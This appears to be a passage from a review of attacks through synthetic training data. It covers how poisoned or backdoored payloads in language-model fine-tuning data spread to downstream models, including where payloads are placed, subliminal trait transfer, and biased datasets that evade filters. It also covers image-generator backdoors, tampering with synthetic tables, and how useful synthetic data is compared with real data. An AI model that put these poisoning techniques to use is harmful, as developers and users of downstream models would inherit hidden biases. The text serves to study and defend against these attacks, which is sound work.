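In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on up to 5,000 question-answer pairs, 2% of them poisoned. They then asked the model ordinary questions and measured the share of answers that contained the payload, the content the attacker wanted to spread. They call this share the infection rate.

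The poison worked on the upstream model but rarely appeared in its answers to ordinary questions. In one experiment, the researchers taught the model a false value for the mathematical constant *e*. The attack succeeded in 100% of direct tests, but only 0.22% of the synthetic answers contained the false value. Five kinds of backdoor had infection rates between 0% and 0.45%. Liang and colleagues write that the rates for ordinary poison stayed below 0.1%, but their tables show rates of up to 1.10%.

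Ordinary poison teaches a model how to respond to a particular subject or trigger, which a developer's prompts seldom include. The researchers examined about 4.3 million prompts from three public datasets and found that at most 0.24% of the prompts in any dataset concerned a poisoned subject. At that rate, a developer's set of 10,000 prompts would include about 24 on that subject. More poison might make the model give the poisoned response to those 24 prompts more reliably, but it would not increase their number.

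Poison spreads much more easily when it affects the tasks that the developer wants to copy. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), researchers poisoned a teacher model so that it inserted advertisements for one organisation into its answers. A student distilled from this teacher inserted them in 73.6% of its answers on the distilled tasks. On tasks that neither model had seen in training, the student inserted advertisements six times as often as the teacher.

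### Hiding the payload in ordinary answers

The Virus Infection Attack puts the payload inside answers about unrelated subjects. For example, an answer about train travel might include a sentence praising a technology company. The model can then learn to add the sentence to answers on any subject, so the attacker does not need to predict the developer's prompts.

Liang and colleagues choose where to insert the payload by looking for phrases that are common but have no usual continuation. They score a phrase $R_c$ as

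$$S_{R_c}=\log N_{R_c}-\log\max_{R_r}N_{R_r},$$

where $N_{R_c}$ is the number of times the phrase appears and the second count is for its most common continuation. If a phrase appears 1,000 times and its most common continuation appears 10 times, the ratio of the two counts is 100. If the same words always follow the phrase, the ratio is 1, and the model would probably produce those words instead of the payload.

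The table shows infection rates for three payloads. For the last row, the researchers also chose answers on related subjects and had a language model write linking text to make the payload fit its surroundings.

| Where the attacker puts the payload | Opinion of a politician | False value of *e* | Praise for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| In separate questions and answers | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
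| At a random point in ordinary answers | 65.14% | 40.38% | 66.74% |
| At the end of ordinary answers | 77.96% | 0.22% | 73.38% |
| After a chosen four-token phrase | 85.64% | 62.38% | 87.82% |
| After a chosen phrase, with linking text | 22.98% | 14.48% | 58.00% |

Most of the increase came from putting the payload inside ordinary answers, since random placement already worked well. Searching for a good phrase helped when the phrases had four tokens, but with three tokens it did no better than random placement on two of the three payloads.

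These rates are surprisingly high, since a model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would include the payload in only about 2% of its answers. The choice of phrase cannot fully explain the difference, because random placement also produced rates far above 2%. Such high rates would also make the attack easy to notice. The researchers used only three versions of each payload, so a developer who counted repeated sentences would probably find them.

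The infection rate also counts answers that contradict the payload. In one published example, the model gives the false value of *e* and then explains that the number is actually π. A downstream model trained on that answer might learn the correction as well.

Embedding the payload often made the attack less effective on the upstream model. With one standard backdoor that produced negative answers, success fell from 99.50% to 56.57%. When the researchers embedded half of the poison and left the other half as separate examples, success rose to 100% and the infection rate was 70.82%. They caution that this mixture does not guarantee success on downstream models.

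In the reported experiments, the basic attack left downstream models about as compromised as the upstream model. The effect persisted over five generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output, while ordinary poison faded after the first. These results appear in a graph without exact figures. The experiments used one relatively small model, and the prompts for generating data came from the same collections as its training examples, so a developer with different prompts might get a lower infection rate.

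### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a preference without mentioning it. Alex Cloud and co-authors called this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper of the same name. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out every answer that wasn't made up solely of correctly formatted numbers. They then took a copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, fine-tuned it on the remaining lists, and asked it in many different ways to name its favourite animal.

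The student named the owl about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change, so training on numbers alone could not explain the increase. Showing a model the lists in a prompt, without training on them, did not transfer the preference. Some students also gave harmful answers after training only on numbers from a teacher that had learned harmful behaviour.

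The student usually had to be built on the same base model as the teacher. Cloud and co-authors proved a result that helps explain why, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta_T$. For any input, let $J$ be a table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\alpha$, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

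$$\Delta_S\approx\alpha J^{\top}J\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\approx\alpha\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input is unrelated to owls. A student with different starting weights would have a different $J$, and the product could be negative. The result applies only to small steps and does not predict how strong the trait will become.

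Later experiments showed that the effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when its system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, was the same as in training. Without a system prompt, the share fell to 12.9%, close to the model's 8.9% before this training. The effect was weaker when LoRA added very few or very many weights, and it disappeared when training updated all the model's weights.

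In contrast, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer after updating all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so LoRA is not necessary, at least in a small model. They also tested how much of the preference the numbers' frequencies alone could carry. They kept the frequencies from the teacher's lists but drew each number independently, so that its position carried no information. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

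### Students built on a different model

Tang and colleagues also varied what the teacher and student had in common. They trained many students with different settings and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no added preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the median increase in probability among those students. The first four rows are for Pythia models.

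| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can occur without the same starting weights, but it is then usually small. A few students were exceptions, and one with different starting weights and data order gained 61.1 points. An attacker who does not control the student's training could not search for the settings that produce such a result.

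Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes Qwen and Llama students trained on one million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in only a few percent. Each setting was run only once, but repeated runs on 200,000 of the sequences showed the same gap. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. A preference hidden in number sequences is therefore mainly a risk for developers whose model shares a base model with the one that generated the data.

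Testing for one suspected preference may not be enough. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that student models sometimes acquire a trait similar but not identical to the teacher's.

### Text that passes the filters

Ordinary text can carry a preference from one model family to another much more effectively than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model answer questions from the Alpaca dataset, with instructions to be brief and to feel positively about a subject such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. They removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the subject. A language model then checked the remaining answers three times and discarded any in which it detected positive sentiment towards it.

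The preference still reached models from other companies. After training on 20,000 answers from Google's Gemma 3, Qwen3 showed the Reagan preference in 96% of tests, Llama 3.1 in 74% and Gemma 4 in 6%. For Catholicism, the rates were 12%, 40% and 38%. Students trained on clean data scored 0%. The rates varied widely, and GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective dataset in favour of Stalin, although Draganov and colleagues describe the attack as working regardless of the models and subject.

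None of the 11 defences applied to the data consistently stopped the attack, even when the defender knew exactly how it worked. In one test, a different model rewrote every answer. In another, a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell clean data from four kinds of poison was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The filters did find some clues. In a dataset written to favour the United Kingdom, one filter removed an answer that listed the British term "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party.

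*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that simple text embeddings, which represent the meaning of words or sentences as numbers, can reveal the hidden subject of a dataset. This is consistent with the failure of the filters, because a bias too faint to identify in one answer may become clear across thousands. A developer may therefore be able to reject a whole poisoned dataset even if filters can't remove the poisoned answers from it.

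The attack also requires a large share of poisoned data. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. The attack's success therefore depended on the percentage of poisoned answers, whereas in the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues it depended on the number of poisoned examples. Unless Draganov and colleagues state otherwise, every answer in their datasets came from the biased teacher, so a developer who mixes data from several sources would weaken the attack.

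### Image generators as suppliers

An image generator can pass a backdoor to a classifier trained on its pictures. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes an attack in which the pictures match the developer's prompts and have correct labels, but those for the attacker's chosen class contain a hidden trigger. The classifier may learn to associate the trigger with that class. Checking whether each picture shows the right object would not reveal the trigger.

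Unlike many backdoors in image generators, the attack works through ordinary prompts. Lapid and Dubin's ControlNet backdoor, for example, needs a mark in the guide picture. Developers generating training data would normally use guide pictures without the mark, so the backdoor would stay inactive. It also had almost no effect when the user gave the guide picture a weight below 0.4 on a scale up to 1. Lapid and Dubin measured success on the generated images, so their results do not show whether a classifier trained on those images would inherit the backdoor.

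The associative poisoning described by Mohus and colleagues works without a trigger in the prompt. If a generator has learned a false link between smiling and wearing glasses, the link will appear in the ordinary pictures it generates, and a classifier trained on them may use one feature to predict the other. To find such a link, a developer has to compare pairs of features, and 40 features make 780 pairs. The developer also has to know how often each pair should occur.

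### Tables damaged at the source

Hospitals, banks and schools may share synthetic tables because the real records are private. The recipient therefore cannot compare the synthetic table with the real one, which makes tampering hard to detect. In *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who is the data owner, the company that generates the synthetic table, or an intruder in either one's systems.

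The researchers tested three generators on three public datasets. They trained classifiers on each synthetic dataset and measured the classifiers' accuracy on real records. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with training on untampered synthetic data. Logistic regression is a simple linear classifier, and a random forest combines many decision trees.

| Tampering | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
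|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 10% of the real labels | −1.32% | −4.69% | −2.87% |
| Flip 30% of the real labels | −2.05% | −9.38% | −4.34% |
| Flip 50% of the real labels | −43.18% | −41.04% | −44.03% |
| Train the generator for too short a time | −1.12% | −1.59% | −1.61% |
| Add heavy noise to the synthetic table | −41.33% | −0.82% | −2.17% |
| Replace the real data with random numbers | −23.79% | −8.59% | −55.53% |

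The label-flipping results give limited support for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that even small changes can substantially reduce accuracy. Accuracy dropped substantially only when 50% of the labels were flipped. Flipping half of all yes/no labels at random removes any information they contain about the records, so almost any classifier would fail.

Their results for removing features are also puzzling. Keeping only the most important 10% of features lowered the neural network's accuracy by 8.89%, while keeping the top half lowered it by 23.04%. The paper calls keeping fewer features the stronger attack, which is true by one measure of distance from the real data but not by accuracy. Label flipping produced the same mismatch between distance and accuracy. The distance increased by 388% when the researchers flipped 10% of the labels and by 295% when they flipped 50%. Even a recipient who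 knew the distance could not tell from it how much damage the tampering had done.

### What the attacker has to control

Some of these attacks require access to the upstream model or to private data, while in others the attacker only has to add data to a public dataset. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022), for example, describes BadDiffusion, which changes both the generator's training data and the steps that add and remove noise. The attacker therefore has to train the generator or fine-tune an existing one, then persuade others to use it.

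| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Share changed in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Virus Infection Attack | Some of the upstream model's fine-tuning examples | 2% |
| ControlNet backdoor | Some of the generator's training images and guide pictures | 1% to 10% |
| Associative poisoning | Some of the generator's training images, with knowledge of the whole dataset | Depends on the size of the false link |
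| Preferences in number sequences | The teacher's instructions or weights | All of the student's fine-tuning data |
| Phantom Transfer | The instructions of the model that writes the data | All of the data in the main tests |
| BadDiffusion | The generator's training data and procedure | The attacker controls the whole process |
| Damage to synthetic tables | The real records, the generator or its output | 10% to 50% in the label-flipping tests |

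Phantom Transfer does not require access to anyone else's model or dataset. An attacker can give biased instructions to a public model and publish its answers as a useful dataset. For the attack to work, developers have to choose that dataset and use it for a large part of their training.

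## How much quality synthetic data retains

The quality of synthetic data can mean four things. Realism is how closely each example resembles a real one. Diversity is how much of the variety in real data the examples include. Label correctness is how often the label fits the example. Usefulness is how well a model trained on the data does the intended task. An attacker needs usefulness, which the other three do not guarantee.

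Random inputs are not realistic, yet Truong and colleagues used them to make a fairly good copy of a house-number classifier. Ye and colleagues generated far more realistic photographs, but their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier was much less accurate without noisy versions of those photographs near the target's decision boundary. A clear picture of a frog is well inside the frog class, so the target's answer gives the surrogate little information about the boundary between frogs and cats.

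Wrong labels can help an attacker, as in label flipping or when a copied model is meant to repeat the target's mistakes. They are a problem when they come from the prompt used to generate a picture and nobody checks them against the result. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, found that generated pictures of an "Airbus A320" often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to associate the A320's name with the appearance of a different aircraft.

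### The retention ratio

A simple measure of usefulness is the retention ratio, which divides the score of a model trained on synthetic data by the score of one trained on real data:

$$R=\frac{s_{\text{syn}}}{s_{\text{real}}}$$

Ideally, the two models have the same design, training procedure and test set. In the main CIFAR-10 test by Ye and colleagues, the copy trained on generated pictures was 82.6% accurate and the one trained on real pictures was 85.3% accurate, so $R$ is 82.6/85.3, or 96.8%.

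StolenLoRA (Wang et al.) reports a different ratio, the copy's accuracy divided by the target's. For the same CIFAR-10 copy, this would be 82.6/88.7, or 93.1%. This ratio measures the whole attack, including the training method, while $R$ is meant to isolate the effect of the data.

The retention ratio also depends on which real data is used for comparison. When StolenLoRA's attacker copied a bird classifier using a different public model, the copy reached 50.14% accuracy with generated pictures and 17.55% with the best selection of web photographs. That is a retention ratio of 286% relative to the web photographs, but the ratio would probably be well below 100% relative to the target's own training set.

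A high ratio may also reflect what the model could do before it saw the data. Subtracting a starting score $s_0$, such as the score for guessing, gives a stricter version:

$$R_0=\frac{s_{\text{syn}}-s_0}{s_{\text{real}}-s_0}$$

Geng and colleagues adapted CLIP, a pretrained image model, to recognise types of aircraft. Its accuracy was 64.9% beforehand, 68.7% after training on 139,000 generated pictures, and 82.7% after training on the same number of real ones. Training on generated pictures therefore reached 83% of the accuracy achieved with real ones, but only 21% of the improvement (3.8 points compared with 17.8).

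Neither ratio shows which examples a model gets wrong. Suppose a test has 980 pictures of common skin conditions and 20 of a rare one. A model trained on real data gets 931 of the common cases and 16 of the rare ones right, for 94.7% accuracy. A model trained on synthetic data gets 921 common cases right but misses every rare one, for 92.1%. The retention ratio is still 97%. Averaging each model's accuracy on the common cases with its accuracy on the rare ones gives 87.5% for the first model and 47.0% for the second, and the ratio falls to 54%. The search for synthetic records in the membership inference attack by Shokri and colleagues also worked badly on rare classes.

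### The effective-sample ratio

Synthetic data are usually cheap to produce in bulk, so an attacker may care less about the score at equal size than about how much data it takes to reach a given score. The effective-sample ratio is

$$E=\frac{n_{\text{real}}}{n_{\text{syn}}},$$

where $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{syn}}$ are the numbers of real and synthetic examples that give the same score. Geng and colleagues needed 500,000 generated aircraft pictures to match 15,000 real ones, at about 72% accuracy. $E$ is therefore 0.03, and each real picture was worth about 33 generated ones.

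The result depends on the test. The 72% comes from linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on the adapted model's features using real labelled pictures. When the adapted models named the aircraft without this step, the one trained on generated pictures was 28.9% accurate and the other 39.5%. This second comparison applies to an attacker with no real pictures, who would need even more generated pictures to catch up.

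The ratio also changes with dataset size. Geng and colleagues estimated that matching all 139,000 real pictures would take nearly 5 million generated ones if the 33-to-1 ratio still held. But accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of generated pictures. If that trend continued at the rate they measured between 139,000 and 250,000 generated pictures, it would take about 8.5 million, or 61 per real picture. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data.

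*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) describes the relationship with a power law, which held for datasets of up to about 4 million images:

$$L(D)=L_I\left(\frac{D}{D_I}\right)^{-k}$$

$L$ is the loss on real test images, $D$ is the number of training images, and $L_I$ is the loss at $D_I$, which is 1.3 million images. The exponent $k$ depends on the generator, its settings and the prompts. Halving the loss would take 32 times as many images if $k$ were 0.2 for real images, and 1,024 times as many if it were 0.1 for synthetic images. A small difference in $k$ can therefore make the effective-sample ratio much worse as the dataset grows.

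Choosing when to generate synthetic data can reduce the amount needed. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) describes a method that generates new images during training and uses accuracy on a validation set to decide when. It outperformed other ways of training on synthetic images while using less data and fewer training steps. However, for the full ImageNet dataset, the validation set consisted of 50,000 real photographs, which a data-free attacker would not have.

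### Newer generators can be worse

Early studies found that classifiers performed much worse when trained on generated images than on real ones. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports that classifiers trained on generated versions of ImageNet often scored more than 30% below those trained on photographs.

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2025. They generated 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt, and trained a standard classifier on them. The table shows its accuracy on real photographs and on new pictures from the same generator.

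| Training pictures | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on generated pictures | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% | 62% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% | 54% |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% | 26% |
| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% | 34% |
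| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% | 14% |

The oldest generator gave the best result, and newer ones clearly tended to do worse. The decline was less consistent than Adamkiewicz and colleagues suggest, since Lumina 2 did better than the older Flux-dev. They found the same trend when they trained models to locate or outline objects.

A loss of diversity appears to be the main cause. The researchers measured density, which counts how many generated pictures fall close to real ones, and coverage, the share of real pictures with at least one generated picture close by. Suppose there are four real pictures, one of a frog on a leaf, one of a frog in a pond, one of a frog in someone's hand and one of a frog in the dark. If 100 generated pictures all resemble the first, density is high but coverage is only 25%. Many of the generators that gave poor results had high density and low coverage.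 Their pictures tended to show one object in the centre of the frame, often with a plain or blurred background.

More detailed prompts raised coverage and accuracy, especially for the generators that had done badly with class names. These prompts were descriptions of each real training photograph, written by a language model. An attacker without real photographs cannot produce such descriptions, but can ask a language model to invent varied ones, as StolenLoRA does.

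Fine detail is a separate problem, and prompts barely improved it. These generators work on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end. Compressing and decoding real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5's software lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on the results from 73.0% to 70.5%. When the classifier used only the fine detail in each image, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. Compression therefore damages fine detail badly but explains only 2.5 points of the 27.5-point gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5's images and real photographs.

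The study used the same low guidance setting for every generator, though other settings might suit the newer ones better. Guidance controls how strictly a generator follows its prompt. The study also trained its classifiers from scratch. An attacker who starts from a strong pretrained model, as in StolenLoRA, depends less on what the generated pictures contain.

### Generated pictures or photographs from the web

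An attacker can also search for real pictures instead of generating them. Geng and colleagues compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with pictures retrieved from LAION-2B, the collection of 2 billion captioned images that the model was trained on. On five recognition tasks, retrieved pictures always did at least as well as the same number of generated ones. Adding generated pictures to 139,000 retrieved aircraft pictures lowered accuracy.

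To find out why, they ran the retrieved aircraft pictures partway through Stable Diffusion's noising and denoising process, which added the generator's typical flaws while mostly preserving the content. Even slight processing lowered accuracy, but the processed pictures still did better than fully generated ones, so visual flaws and wrong content in the generated pictures both contributed to the gap.

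Wang and colleagues usually got better results from generated pictures than from web photographs, but their web collection had 3 million images, less than 1/600 of LAION-2B. A collection that small may contain few pictures of the target's subject. The choice between retrieving and generating therefore depends on how many relevant pictures the attacker can find. Geng and colleagues searched the captions of all 2 billion images in LAION-2B and found only 139,000 suitable aircraft pictures.

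Resemblance to the target's training data did not fully determine the quality of the copy either. Wang and colleagues measured resemblance with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and spread of image features and is lower for more similar datasets. For food, their generated pictures had an FID of 19.54, compared with 50.04 for the photographs that Knockoff Nets selected. Yet the photographs gave a slightly better copy when the attacker had the same public model as the target. With a different public model, the generated pictures gave a much better copy.

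### Why synthetic tests mislead

A data-free attacker can test a classifier only on synthetic examples, where accuracy can be much higher than on real ones. In the table of generators, the classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures was 97.9% accurate on other Qwen-Image pictures but 9.9% accurate on photographs. An attacker who chose a generator by accuracy on synthetic pictures would have picked one of the worst.

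Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, studied when success on synthetic data carries over to real data. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the frequencies of an input $x$ in real and synthetic data, and $e(x)$ the chance that the model gets it wrong. If no input is more than $M$ times as common in real data as in synthetic data, then

$$\text{real error}=\sum_x p(x)\,e(x)\;\le\; M\sum_x q(x)\,e(x)=M\times\text{synthetic error}.$$

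This simplifies one of their results. If pictures of frogs in the dark make up 10% of the real data and 1% of the synthetic data, $M$ is at least 10. A model that fails on all of these pictures and no others has an error of 1% on the synthetic data and 10% on the real data. If the synthetic data contain no such pictures, no finite $M$ exists and the guarantee no longer holds.

The researchers then checked how much real and generated pictures overlap. They had a model describe ImageNet photographs of bears and big cats, and gave the descriptions to four current image generators, including FLUX.2 and HunyuanImage 3.0. A neural network could tell the photographs and the generated pictures apart almost perfectly, which suggests very little overlap. To demonstrate the worst case, they trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated pictures and deliberately mislabelled photographs. It had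 an error rate of up to 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on photographs.

Odunlami and colleagues point out that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. When they trained 90 network designs on generated pictures alone, the designs with lower error on generated pictures also tended to have lower error on photographs. This does not contradict Adamkiewicz and colleagues, because the comparison is between networks trained on pictures from the same generator. A synthetic test can therefore help an attacker choose a network design, but it is a poor way to choose a generator.

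### Text and subjective tasks

For text, the loss in quality depends heavily on the task. In 2023, Zhuoyan Li and co-authors had GPT-3.5 write training examples for ten classification tasks and compared classifiers trained on them with classifiers trained on real text. The synthetic text worked nearly as well on fairly objective tasks, such as sorting news by topic or recognising spam, and much worse on subjective ones, such as detecting humour. Within a task, classifiers trained on synthetic text did better on texts whose labels people agreed on.

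Language models asked for sarcastic comments tend to write obviously sarcastic ones, while people often disagree about whether real ones are sarcastic. Including a few real examples in the prompt generally helped. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the gap between synthetic and real data may have narrowed.

The text results of Ye and colleagues fit this pattern, although they include no task as subjective as humour. The retention ratio was 96% for BBC news topics and 94% for film reviews. Extraction avoids part of the problem because the target model labels each text, but the attacker still needs ambiguous texts to learn how the target handles them.

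### Model collapse

Repeated generation can reduce quality further. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Ilia Shumailov and co-authors trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. In a process the researchers called model collapse, the models gradually lost the rare parts of the original data and eventually produced a narrow range of outputs.

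A bell curve is enough to show the effect. Suppose a developer has 100 real measurements from a curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They calculate the sample's mean and variance, draw 100 new values from the curve with those settings, discard the old values and repeat. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so its variance comes out too small by a factor of $1-1/n$ on average, where $n$ is the sample size. After $t$ rounds the average variance is

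$$\mathbb E[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{t}.$$

With $n=100$, the average variance is 0.99 after one round, 0.90 after ten, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. The mean also drifts, because each round adds a new random error. Its typical distance from the true mean is 0.1 after one round and 0.8 after 100. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, a standard correction, keeps the average variance at 1, but most runs still narrow over time because percentage changes compound. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the original.

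### Keeping the real data

Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-authors replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers do not normally discard old data. If each round adds 100 new values to all the earlier ones, the batch in round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total, and its random error moves the mean by only $1/i$ as much. The average squared distance from the true mean then has a limit:

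$$\mathbb E[\mu_t^2]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac1{i^2}=\frac{\pi^2}{6n}$$

With $n=100$, the typical distance never exceeds 0.13, and the average variance never drops below 0.98. Gerstgrasser and co-authors proved a bound with the same factor, $\pi^2/6$, for linear regression. They also found in experiments with language and image models that accumulating data avoided collapse. Shumailov and co-authors had themselves found that keeping 10% of the original data left only minor damage.

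*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and co-authors, shows that for certain regression models, even 1% synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving the result. The paper uses "collapse" to mean this limit on improvement, while Gerstgrasser and co-authors use it to mean an error that grows with every round, so both findings can be right.

Most attacks in this field generate data once or return to an outside source in every round. Extraction loops get fresh labels from the target, and Self-Instruct put six human-written tasks into every prompt. In the bell-curve example, one round lowers the share of values more than three standard deviations from the centre only from 0.27% to about 0.26%. The large losses that Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured after one round must therefore have another cause, mainly the generators' tendency to produce typical pictures. An attacker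 who has no real data cannot correct this by keeping some in the training set.

### Retention across attacks

The table gives both ratios for the main attacks. The stricter ratio subtracts the score for guessing or, for distillation, the model's score before training.

| Attack and study | Synthetic data | Real data | Retention ratio | Stricter ratio | Why the comparison is unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
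| Extraction, CIFAR-10 (Ye and colleagues) | 82.6% accuracy | 85.3% | 97% | 96% | The attacker with real data also knew the target's architecture, and the generator may have trained on CIFAR-10 |
| Extraction, CIFAR-10 (Zhuang and colleagues) | 27.4% accuracy | 76.7% | 36% | 26% | The query budgets were equal, but the generator was older and had only class names |
| Membership inference, CIFAR-10 (Ye and colleagues) | AUC of 0.54 | 0.67 | 81% | 24% | The attacker with real data had the target's own training and test records, without knowing which were which |
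| Membership inference, shopping (Shokri and colleagues) | About 73% accuracy | About 96% | 76% | 50% | Finding the synthetic records took about 4.7 million queries to the target |
| Distillation (Self-Instruct) | Score of 39.9 | 40.8 | 98% | 97% | GPT-3 learned from its own text, and OpenAI trained the comparison model on different tasks |
| Poisoning (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents created a backdoor | Not tested | – | – | Nobody compared the program's documents with handwritten ones |

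The two CIFAR-10 extraction results differ from each other more than the results for different attacks do, so the table does not show which attacks tolerate synthetic data better than others. The membership inference results also depend heavily on the choice of ratio.

For poisoning, the relevant score would be the attack's success rate with generated documents divided by its success rate with the same number of handwritten ones. Since 250 documents were enough for the attack, researchers could write a comparison set by hand.

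## What automated generation costs compared with manual work

Synthetic data that are only a few percent as useful as real data can still be the better choice if they are cheap enough. To compare the two, an attacker needs to know the cost of generating enough synthetic data to match one hand-made example, which can be far more than the cost of generating one synthetic example.

### A cost model

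Let $g$ be the cost of generating an example and $q$ the cost of labelling it, which in extraction is the price of a query to the target. If a share $y$ of the examples survives filtering, each usable one costs

$$c=\frac{g+q}{y}.$$

Matching one hand-made example with synthetic data costs $c/E$, where $c$ is the cost of one synthetic example and $E$, the effective-sample ratio, is the number of hand-made examples that one synthetic example is worth.

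Suppose a language model writes film reviews for US$0.0002 each, the target labels them for $0.001 each, and 80% of the labeled reviews survive filtering. Each usable review then costs $0.0015. If a usable review is worth 0.15 of a hand-made one ($E$ = 0.15), matching one hand-made review costs $0.01.

Automation also has fixed costs, which do not depend on the size of the dataset. Someone has to write the software, pay for the computers that train the surrogate, get access to the target and check that the data are usable. If these add $F$ to the bill and a hand-made example costs $h$, automation becomes cheaper once the attacker needs the equivalent of

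$$n^*=\frac{F}{h-c/E}$$

hand-made examples. With $h$ at $0.10 and $F$ at $2,000, that is about 22,000 reviews. If $c/E$ is higher than $h$, automation never becomes cheaper, however large the dataset.

The formula for $c$ applies when the attacker pays to label every example and filters afterwards, as Ye and colleagues did. In CaBaGE, the attacker selects 250 of every 1,000 images before querying the target, so the cost per usable example is $g/y+q$. At the prices in the film review example, selecting a quarter of the reviews before labelling would cost $0.0018 per usable review, compared with $0.0048 for labelling them all first.

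### The price of human work

The price of a human label depends mostly on how long the labeling takes and who can do it. In 2019, Joshua Peterson and co-authors paid online crowd workers $1.50 to sort 200 CIFAR-10 pictures into the ten classes, or $0.0075 per label.

Writing examples by hand costs more. For SQuAD, a 2016 collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Pranav Rajpurkar and co-authors paid crowd workers $9 an hour. Workers were asked to spend four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and marking the answers. At that rate, the 18,896 paragraphs in the training set cost about $11,300, or $0.13 per question, before the platform's commission.

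Expert labels cost far more. CUAD, a 2021 dataset of legal contracts, has about 13,000 expert labels, and its creators valued the work at over $2 million, or roughly $150 per label. They assumed a lawyer's rate of $500 an hour, although law students did much of the work, so the figure is an estimate of the work's value rather than the amount paid.

### Machine labels and crowd workers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compares the price and accuracy of human and machine labels on the same 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate content. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, what position it took on a US internet law, which of six topics it covered and how it framed the issue.

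ChatGPT and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk received the same written instructions, without worked examples. A label counted as correct if it matched the one that two trained political science students had agreed on. On average, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers. It cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price, so a human label cost around $0.09.

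Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at the default setting and 97% at a less random one. Two trained students agreed 79% of the time, and two crowd workers 56%. But two runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between two people.

The accuracy figures are also inflated, because the researchers left out texts on which the students disagreed, which were probably the harder ones. Even without those texts, ChatGPT's accuracy at judging relevance, a yes/no task, ranged from 83% for tweets by members of Congress to 59% for a new sample from January 2023. It often misjudged tweets about the suspension of particular users, which the instructions did not cover. The researchers needed the students' labels to discover that accuracy was as low as 59%, and the $0.003 does not include the cost of those labels.

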